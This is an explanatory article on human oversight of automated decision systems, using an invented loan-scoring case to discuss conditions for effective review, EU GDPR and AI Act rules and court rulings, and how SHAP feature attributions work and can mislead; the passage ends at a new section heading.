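# Human Oversight of AI: How Explanations, Adjustable Systems and Governance Tools Make Human Review Possible, and Where They Fail

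## What human oversight is and what a reviewer needs

Human oversight of AI is the work of people assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene in it to reduce the risk of harm. Lenders use AI systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to rank candidates, and hospitals use them to flag scans that may show a haemorrhage. These systems all make mistakes, so laws and ethical guidelines call for a person to be able to review their output and step in. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires this for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people supervise automation in aircraft, nuclear power stations and factories, and research on AI oversight borrows heavily from their work.

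A reviewer is the person who oversees a system's outputs or operation. Two organisations are usually involved as well: the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer, and its loan officers may be reviewers.

The definition above condenses a longer one by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because it is deliberate, an organisation has to name the people, train them and give them a defined place in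 its structure, rather than rely on whoever happens to be at the screen.

The definition grew out of a week-long seminar in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, says that one working group stressed that training, system design and organisational conditions enable oversight but are not themselves oversight. On this view, an explanation on a screen is only an aid that a reviewer may use. Whether engineering work counts as oversight is less settled. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), excludes engineering decisions even when the reviewer makes them, whereas Gaube and colleagues count retraining a faulty system as an intervention.

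### A refused loan

An invented case makes the parts of the definition easier to see. A lender scores every applicant by the same rule. The score starts at 40. It rises by 10 for each year in the current job, up to a maximum of 30, and it falls by 15 for each missed payment and by 10 for a new address. The lender approves at 50 or more. One applicant has two years in the job, one missed payment and a new address:

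40 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 35

The lender refuses the loan. But the applicant had paid on time, and somebody wrongly recorded the payment as missed. With a correct record, the score would be 50 and the lender would approve the loan.

The rule worked as its designers intended, and the fault is in the input data. Anyone can check the arithmetic in this example, but real scoring models are far more complicated.

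### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer gathers cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to act. The reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output (overreliance) or rejecting a correct one (underreliance).

In their model, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available, that the reviewer notices it, and that the reviewer interprets it correctly. If the loan officer's screen shows only "35, refuse", even a careful officer has no cue to find. If the screen also shows the payment history, and a bank statement in the file contradicts it, the cue is available, but an officer with a long queue may still overlook it. An officer who does notice the contradiction also has to understand that it matters because those 15 points decide the case.

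Intervention depends on the reviewer's capability and on the feasibility of the action. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with colleagues. Feasibility covers whether a suitable action exists at that moment, how much effort and money it takes, and what damage a wrong intervention would do. Some actions have wider effects than others. The loan officer might override the refusal, which replaces the system's output in this one case. Correcting the payment record would also help the same applicant next time, and finding out how the false entry got there might help other people.

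The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes intervention more narrowly, as overriding, suspending or disregarding an automated output. It also warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient and the organisation should not put it into use before dealing with the risks.

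The two activities form a cycle, because each intervention changes what there is to monitor next. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist notices that the tool has flagged a bleed that is not there, judges that the error could harm the patient, overrides it and changes the report. A safety officer who sees the same error recur across many patients can have the hospital suspend the tool for the affected conditions.

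How much a deployer can expect from human oversight depends on how ambitious the goal is. The least demanding goal is what Gaube and colleagues call handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the reviewer has to recognise a bad output that the system presents like any other. The most demanding goal is synergy, where the reviewer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

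### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of oversight often describe a person's role in relation to a loop. Someone "in the loop" takes part in each decision, while someone "on the loop" supervises a system that runs by itself. Some writers add "over the loop". DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, for example, uses it to mean broader governance of the whole system. People use these terms loosely. "In the loop" can describe a worker who labels training examples or a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation.

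In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the spatial image with a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and has a constitutive role, which Baum and Laux call a gate. If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed the result, the person is on the loop and has a corrective role, which they call a switch.

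The difference between a gate and a switch can be hard to see from outside. An officer is a gate if the lender sends no refusal letter until the officer clicks "confirm". If the lender changes the system so that letters go out at midnight unless the officer holds one back, the officer becomes a switch. The officer may still sit at the same desk and read the same files, but falling ill no longer delays the letters. An older scale of automation levels, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, treats this change as just one more step. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time.

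Baum and Laux also separate corrective roles by their timing:

- In the synchronous mode, the reviewer can step in before an output takes effect. The amount of time that passes is irrelevant. A lender that holds a week's refusals until an officer has looked through them still belongs here.
- In the asynchronous mode, the reviewer looks at logs or samples afterwards and corrects how the system will behave in future.
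- In the anticipatory mode, somebody sets limits on what the system may do before it runs, and revises those limits in the light of its behaviour.

One person can hold several of these roles at once. The driver of a partly automated car may have to confirm each lane change (a gate), and may be able to overrule the car's chosen route (a switch) and adjust the emergency brake's sensitivity, although the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct.

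Baum and Laux conclude from this that oversight is always a corrective role, which departs from ordinary usage. They argue that an overseer must also be prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement is a necessary step in the decision but not an overseer. This definition is stricter than it needs to be for most purposes, since a loan officer who has to confirm each refusal and actually reads the file is plainly supervising the system too. Baum and Laux allow for that, and say that such an officer holds two roles, which may conflict. On either view, a signature on every decision proves that a person took part, but not that the person checked anything.

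### Four forms of oversight

The European Commission's February 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence, a precursor to the AI Act, gives a more practical, non-exhaustive list with four entries.

Under prior approval, an output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. The Commission's example is the rejection of an application for social security benefits. Under later review, the output takes effect at once but a person can review it afterwards, as when an AI system rejects a credit card application. Under live monitoring, a person watches the system in operation and can deactivate it, for instance with a stop button in a driverless car. Designers can also build in operational limits, so that a driverless car, for example, stops when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable or always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle in front.

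Prior approval and live monitoring fit the causal test well, because a person can block a decision before it takes effect or stop the system while it runs. The other two forms, asynchronous correction and limits built into the design, fit less well. Baum and Laux tie asynchronous correction to the system's future behaviour, but a person refused a credit card wants that refusal reversed. That depends on contestability, the ability of the affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed, and in many schemes nobody looks at the case until that person complains. Baum and Laux count built-in limits as human involvement only if someone can revise them while the system is in service.

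For the refused applicant, the form of oversight greatly affects whether anyone finds the false entry. Prior approval gives an officer one chance to find it before any harm occurs. Later review puts the burden on the applicant, who may not know that the entry exists. Live monitoring of the whole system would probably miss it, because a score of 35 looks normal. A design limit, such as requiring a second source for every missed payment, would help only if somebody had foreseen this kind of error.

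### Four conditions for effective review

A person assigned to one of these forms of oversight may still be ineffective. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions for achieving this, and they call a reviewer effective only if all four hold. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts the same conditions and describes real cases in which oversight failed.

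*Causal power* is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a reviewer needs varies by system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard its recommendation and report problems to the provider. A stop button that does not work only appears to give the reviewer this power. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual adjusted school-leavers' grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

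*Epistemic access* means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. In the loan case, the officer needs to know that a missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 15 points, and also that the payment record may be false. An explanation of the score can supply only the first of these. It will correctly list the missed payment as a reason for the refusal, but it won't show that the applicant actually paid on time.

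*Self-control* means that the reviewer can decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Exhaustion, intoxication or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. In a similar case in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver had been watching a television show on a phone, and the investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and a system design that did too little to prevent it.

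*Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. A reviewer who acts in bad faith lacks these intentions, but so can one whose duties conflict. For example, a personnel manager's duty to invite only the best candidates may conflict with the duty to correct unfair rankings. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. Many passed them on without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

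The conditions often fail together. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had causal power on paper, because they were authorized to override the algorithm. But they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

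Sterz and colleagues note that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make up a familiar account of moral responsibility. They summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A loan officer who could not have known about the false entry, or could not have acted on it, is therefore not morally responsible for the refusal, even if the deployer's job description says otherwise. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each condition is enough, and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree to be judged in context.

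### What design can supply

The system itself has to provide some of what a reviewer needs. Sterz and colleagues discuss five technical design features and say which conditions each usually supports. The middle column applies these features to the loan case.

| Design feature | Example at the lender | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention options | A button that overrides the refusal or halts the scoring | Causal power |
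| Adaptability | A setting that slows the queue or adds payment records to the screen | Causal power and epistemic access |
| Understandability | The points behind the score, or a what-if calculator | Epistemic access |
| Readable inputs and outputs | A note on what counts as a "missed payment" | Epistemic access |
| Preselection of cases | A filter that picks out the refusals most in need of review | Epistemic access |

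Understandability is close to what most of the literature calls explainability, meaning the features of a system that let a person find out why it produced an output. Adaptability lets a person change how a system works or what it shows, whereas an intervention option such as an override replaces one output. Adaptability is the only one of the five that supports two conditions.

Preselection saves the most labour but carries its own risk, because the reviewer never sees the cases that the filter doesn't select. If the lender sent its officers only borderline scores, such as those between 45 and 55, no officer would review the refused applicant's score of 35.

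None of the five features supports self-control or fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues say these depend on the reviewer and the workplace: training, conscientiousness, motivation, job design, and the absence of exhaustion and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The EDPS checklist includes measures that a software developer cannot deliver with the product, such as a maximum workload per shift, rotation between tasks, rest periods after demanding decisions, and the authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

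The division rests on reasoning, not measurement, and Sterz and colleagues say that parts of it need considerable empirical research. It is also not strict. A reviewer who can slow the queue will tire less quickly, so adaptability may help with self-control. Still, it seems broadly right that design can give a reviewer knowledge and power but does much less to make the reviewer attentive or willing.

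### Four views of what makes review real

People who accept all four conditions still disagree about which one is usually missing, and about whether a deployer can realistically supply it.

- Some hold that explanations make review possible, because a reviewer who does not know why the system produced an output has no basis for questioning it.
- Others hold that reviewers need the power to change the system, since someone who can only accept or reject single outputs will meet the same fault again in the next file.
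- On an institutional view, oversight is the work of organisations, which must keep the records, divide the duties and open their systems to outside examination, because no individual at a screen can see enough.
- Sceptics regard human review as mostly a false safeguard, and Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, warns that a procedure which law finds attractive for being easy to implement and observe may turn into "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

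## What the law requires of designers and users of AI

EU lawmakers have not picked one of these four views. Their rules give affected people a right to an explanation, require that reviewers can override a system, and make organisations appoint and train those reviewers. Of the two main laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits the decisions a machine may take alone. The other, the AI Act of 2024, regulates the systems themselves, but its rules on human oversight do not apply yet.

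### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a ban in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

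The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A lender that relies on the contract exception could let a machine refuse the loan, but it would have to have a person intervene if the applicant asked.

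Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count. Otherwise, a lender could avoid both the ban and the safeguards by paying someone to click "confirm". A legal commentary on Mondaq likewise concludes that the intervention must involve real reflection and deliberation. A loan refusal is therefore still solely automated in law if the officer who has to confirm it never looks beyond the score.

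### When a score is already a decision

The OQ case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

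The Court ruled in December 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the calculation was plainly automated. The effects were significant enough because, as the German court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

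The CJEU also wanted to close a gap. If the bank's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

Under this ruling, a company that calculates credit scores for a bank falls under Article 22 if the bank's loan refusals nearly always follow the score, even if an employee reads each file before refusing. The Court did not say how often the bank's staff would have to depart from the score for the company to fall outside Article 22.

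### What explanation the applicant can demand

In the second case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

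A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help determine what information the company still had to give CK. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's answer.

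In February 2025 the CJEU adopted a different standard, under which the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, but the company must explain even a complex system. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in the data would have changed the result.

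That is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. In the invented loan case, it might read, "Without the missed payment, your score would have been 50 and we would have approved the loan." The loan officer would not learn from this that the entry was false, but the applicant would see at once what to dispute. The GDPR also gives people a right to have false data corrected.

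A company can no longer refuse access outright by citing trade secrets. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) concludes from SCHUFA and national case law that explainable AI is essential for meeting these transparency duties. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment partly supports this. It does not require a particular technique, but a lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone will struggle to explain the decision truthfully.

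The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed redrafting it as part of a wider reform of EU digital rules. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that member state governments had agreed their position and would next negotiate with the Parliament.

### What Article 14 asks of a system

The GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act deals with the person reviewing it. The high-risk systems that Article 14 covers include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

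Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The fourth paragraph of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the system must enable a reviewer to do. The Act mentions few concrete devices apart from a "stop" button, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | Design feature this calls for |
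|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Readable inputs and outputs, known error rates, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings, or a screen that asks for the reviewer's own view before it shows the score |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation, such as the points behind a score |
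| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | An override button, and a way to decide the case without the score |
| (e) | Intervene in the operation or bring the system to a safe halt | A stop control and a fallback, such as a queue for manual processing |

Point (b) is the least demanding because it requires only that reviewers can remain *aware* of the tendency to over-rely on a system. An on-screen warning would arguably achieve that, but reviewers who know about automation bias can still give in to it.

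The list barely covers adaptability. Points (d) and (e) let a reviewer reject an output or halt the system, and the phrase "intervene in the operation" might include changing a setting. But nothing in the list clearly entitles a reviewer to change how the system weighs missed payments or to have a recurring fault repaired.

The five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under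 EU or national law.

### Who owes what

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the oversight measures from Article 14.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. The lender's software supplier would therefore have to provide the override button, and the lender would have to employ an officer who knows when to press it and is allowed to. Of the four things overseers must have, only "support" covers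 workload and incentives, which largely determine the reviewer's attention and motives.

This division assumes that the provider understands its own product. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined a case where that is doubtful. Working with a bank's software and compliance teams, they turned the Act's requirements into guiding questions for a hiring system built on another company's language model. The system extracts information from CVs, converts it into numbers, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist before a recruiter makes the final decision. The hiring system's provider is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues argue that the deployer then lacks this information too, and may struggle to oversee the system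 meaningfully.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects a person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not *solely* automated, so real human review does not remove the right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

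### When the duties begin

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law, such as medical devices.

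The lawmakers gave two main reasons for the changes: technical standards were late, and national authorities were slow to be set up. They did not change the wording of Article 14. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time.

Many high-risk systems will remain exempt after the new dates, because the rules will not cover a system already on the market before its date unless its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. If the lender's scoring product goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, the lender could still be using it years later without any duty under Article 14. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption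 ends on 2 August 2030.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear what an applicant could claim under Article 86 before then.

The Omnibus also relaxed a general duty on training. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must take measures that support its development. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that reviewers be competent.

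### Turning "meaningful" into tests

Neither law defines meaningful oversight. The EDPS offered working definitions in its 2025 report. Oversight is meaningful if the person's active involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and effective if it has a tangible good influence on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The report is not a legal interpretation. Much of it lists assumptions that organisations wrongly make:

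- *The system will stay within the conditions its designers expected.* In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.
- *The system will hand over difficult cases.* A symptom checker that Babylon Health provided for patients of Britain's National Health Service missed signs of serious conditions, including heart attacks.
- *Automation does not influence the reviewer's judgement.* When 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong.
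- *A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.* Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say over a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, but frequently followed its recommendation.
- *Reviewers have the authority to decide.* Some hesitate to override because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right.
- *A person and a machine together work better than either alone.* On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots with too little training struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed.

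The fourth assumption is the most directly relevant to Article 22. When reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume the process is automated and supervise it accordingly.

In May 2026 the EDPS published a checklist that turns such warnings into items an organisation can tick off. Reviewers should see plain-language reasons and a confidence score for each output. More than one person should independently check decisions with serious consequences, and organisations should have a procedure for settling disagreements. They should also test from time to time how reviewers decide without the system.

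Other checklist items concern measures such as the error detection rate, override frequency and average reaction time. Override frequency is easy to measure but hard to interpret. If loan officers override 2% of refusals, the system may be very good or the officers may be inattentive. To calculate a detection rate, the lender has to know how many errors there were. The checklist points to a solution, which is to introduce anomalies on purpose and record how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. If the lender planted 50 false payment entries in test files and its officers found 30, their detection rate would be 60%. The lender would also need to count the correct refusals that officers overturned, because an officer who overrides everything would find all 50.

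The checklist has limited force. It is written only for the EU's own institutions, which can use it to assess themselves but not to establish legal compliance. It also sets no pass mark for any of its measures.

### The UK and California

The UK has moved away from Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions by machine alone on most legal grounds, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. People still have the right to learn about such a decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Token human involvement is therefore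 not enough, but the Act does not specify what the human has to do.

California's privacy regulations are more specific. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those on lending and employment, have until January 2027 to comply. A tool falls outside these rules if a human reviewer meets three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A loan officer who sees only "35, refuse" would fail the second condition. An officer who knows how to interpret the score, compares it with the bank statement in the file and is free to approve the loan would meet all three. None of the conditions depends on whether the reviewer catches errors.

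### What remains undefined

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it, too, sets no minimum detection rate, no minimum time per case and no method for testing either. A regulator could far more easily check whether a system has an override button than whether people use it well.

Technical standards and official guidance should fill in some of the detail. The Omnibus keeps the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, without adding a deadline. Standards matter because the Act presumes that a system that follows a harmonised standard complies with the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, shows that these standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and Europe's standards bodies missed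 deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 the bodies published one, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and they are still developing the others. A provider preparing for December 2027 therefore has no harmonised standard to follow for human oversight.

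## The view that explanations make review possible

A loan officer whose screen shows only "35, refuse" can either accept the refusal without reviewing it or ignore the score and assess the applicant from scratch, which makes the system pointless. Supporters of explanations argue that reasons also let the officer check how the system reached its result.

Miller (2023) says in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that a reviewer who isn't given reasons has only the system's overall accuracy and their own expertise to go on. The accuracy figure is the same for every applicant, so it can't help the officer decide which refusals to doubt. Miller finds it unsurprising that experts then rely on their own judgement, while novices rely too much on the tool.

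The applicant also needs reasons, because nobody can contest a refusal without knowing what to dispute. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) pointed out that EU law let people correct false data about themselves but did not oblige a company to tell them which data had affected its decision, so someone with a long history might have to check tens of thousands of entries. The CJEU's 2025 judgment in the Dun & Bradstreet case has since narrowed that gap.

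The view also has institutional support. The EU's expert group on AI made "explicability" one of its four ethical principles. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) summarises this principle as the need to be transparent about AI decision-making, but argues that the AI Act demands much more of designers. The appliedAI Institute's guide to Article 14, *Human Oversight*, states more directly that explanations "provide the basis for humans to decide whether to use or disregard outputs". Sterz and colleagues are more cautious, since explainability serves only one of their four conditions.

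### Models simple enough to read

If a person can read a model, the model itself is the plainest explanation. The invented lender's rule has only three inputs and a threshold, so an officer who has the rule needs nothing else to see why the applicant scored 35. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

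Designers can write a readable model by hand, or they can let a computer learn one from data, as long as they restrict the model's form. They can limit the number of inputs, require the score to move in only one direction as an input rises, or let each input add its own points to the score. The lender's rule meets all three restrictions.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes an algorithm called CORELS that searched past cases for short if-then patterns and produced three rules that predict re-arrest from a person's age and number of past crimes. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 factors.

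### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution is meant for models that nobody can read, and it assigns each input a share of the responsibility for one output. The best-known tool, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's earnings among members whose contributions depend on who else takes part. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and the prediction as their joint earnings.

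The calculation starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess about an applicant before anything is known. It then adds the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected score. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. For input i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that set. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that score from also learning i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Σ adds the results for every possible S.

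Suppose the lender's average applicant gets +22 for years in the job, −3 for missed payments and −2 for a new address. The average score is then 40 + 22 − 3 − 2 = 57. The refused applicant's terms are +20, −15 and −10. With three inputs, the missed payment can follow four different sets:

| Inputs already known | Expected score before | Expected score after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
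| None | 57 | 45 | −12 | 1/3 |
| Years in job | 55 | 43 | −12 | 1/6 |
| Address | 49 | 37 | −12 | 1/6 |
| Years in job and address | 47 | 35 | −12 | 1/3 |

The missed payment's attribution is therefore −12. The change is the same in every row because the lender's rule simply adds its terms, and because the example assumes that the inputs are unrelated to each other across applicants. In such cases there is a shortcut, which is to subtract the average applicant's term from this applicant's:

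- Years in job: 20 − 22 = −2
- Missed payment: −15 − (−3) = −12
- New address: −10 − (−2) = −8

The three attributions sum to −22, which is exactly the gap between the average score of 57 and the applicant's 35.

The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender subtracted a further 6 points from anyone with both a missed payment and a new address, and compared this applicant with someone who had neither. The missed payment would lower the score by 15 points if it came first and by 21 if it came second, so its attribution would be the average, −18, and the address's would be −13. The method splits the extra 6 points equally between them.

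According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the Shapley value is the only attribution method with four properties: the shares add up to the whole gap, inputs with identical effects get identical shares, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and the attributions for two models added together are the sums of their separate attributions. The third property holds if the calculation varies each input independently, but not if it follows the correlations in the data. In that case, an applicant's postcode could get a share even if the model ignores it, because postcode is related to inputs the model does use.

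The computation needed for an exact result grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs form 8 possible sets, but 30 form more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. A fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees, but for most other models the tools estimate the result.

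### Why an attribution can mislead

An attribution depends on the group that the applicant is compared with. If the lender's average applicant got +18 for years in the job instead of +22, the refused applicant's two years would count as +2 instead of −2, even though the applicant and the rule were the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the score falls as an input rises, and the person's value for that input is 4. The input's attribution is −3 when other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, and +12 when they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. Raising the input would lower the person's score in both cases, so the person can't tell from the sign of the attribution whether to raise or lower the input.

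The way someone prepares the data also affects the explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped people's ages into ranges without changing the model, and in one person's explanation age fell from the most important input to the fifth. A lender could do this on purpose to hide its reliance on age.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that SHAP's definition of importance is itself flawed. One of their examples is a model with two inputs, each of which can be 0 or 1:

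| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the top row. As long as the first input is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second input is, so only changing the first input can change the result. Yet the first input's SHAP score is 0 and the second's is 0.25. The first input scores 0 because two changes cancel out. Learning it before the second input raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1, and learning it after the second input lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1.

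Their remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. The first input then scores 1 and the second scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings of the most important inputs on 11 datasets and report essentially no correlation, but their figures vary more than that suggests. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset called iris.

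The disagreement is partly about what "important" means. A SHAP score measures how far an input moves the output away from the average, while the corrected score measures whether the output depends on that input at all. An officer who wants to know what could overturn a refusal needs something closer to the corrected score.

### Searching for the smallest change

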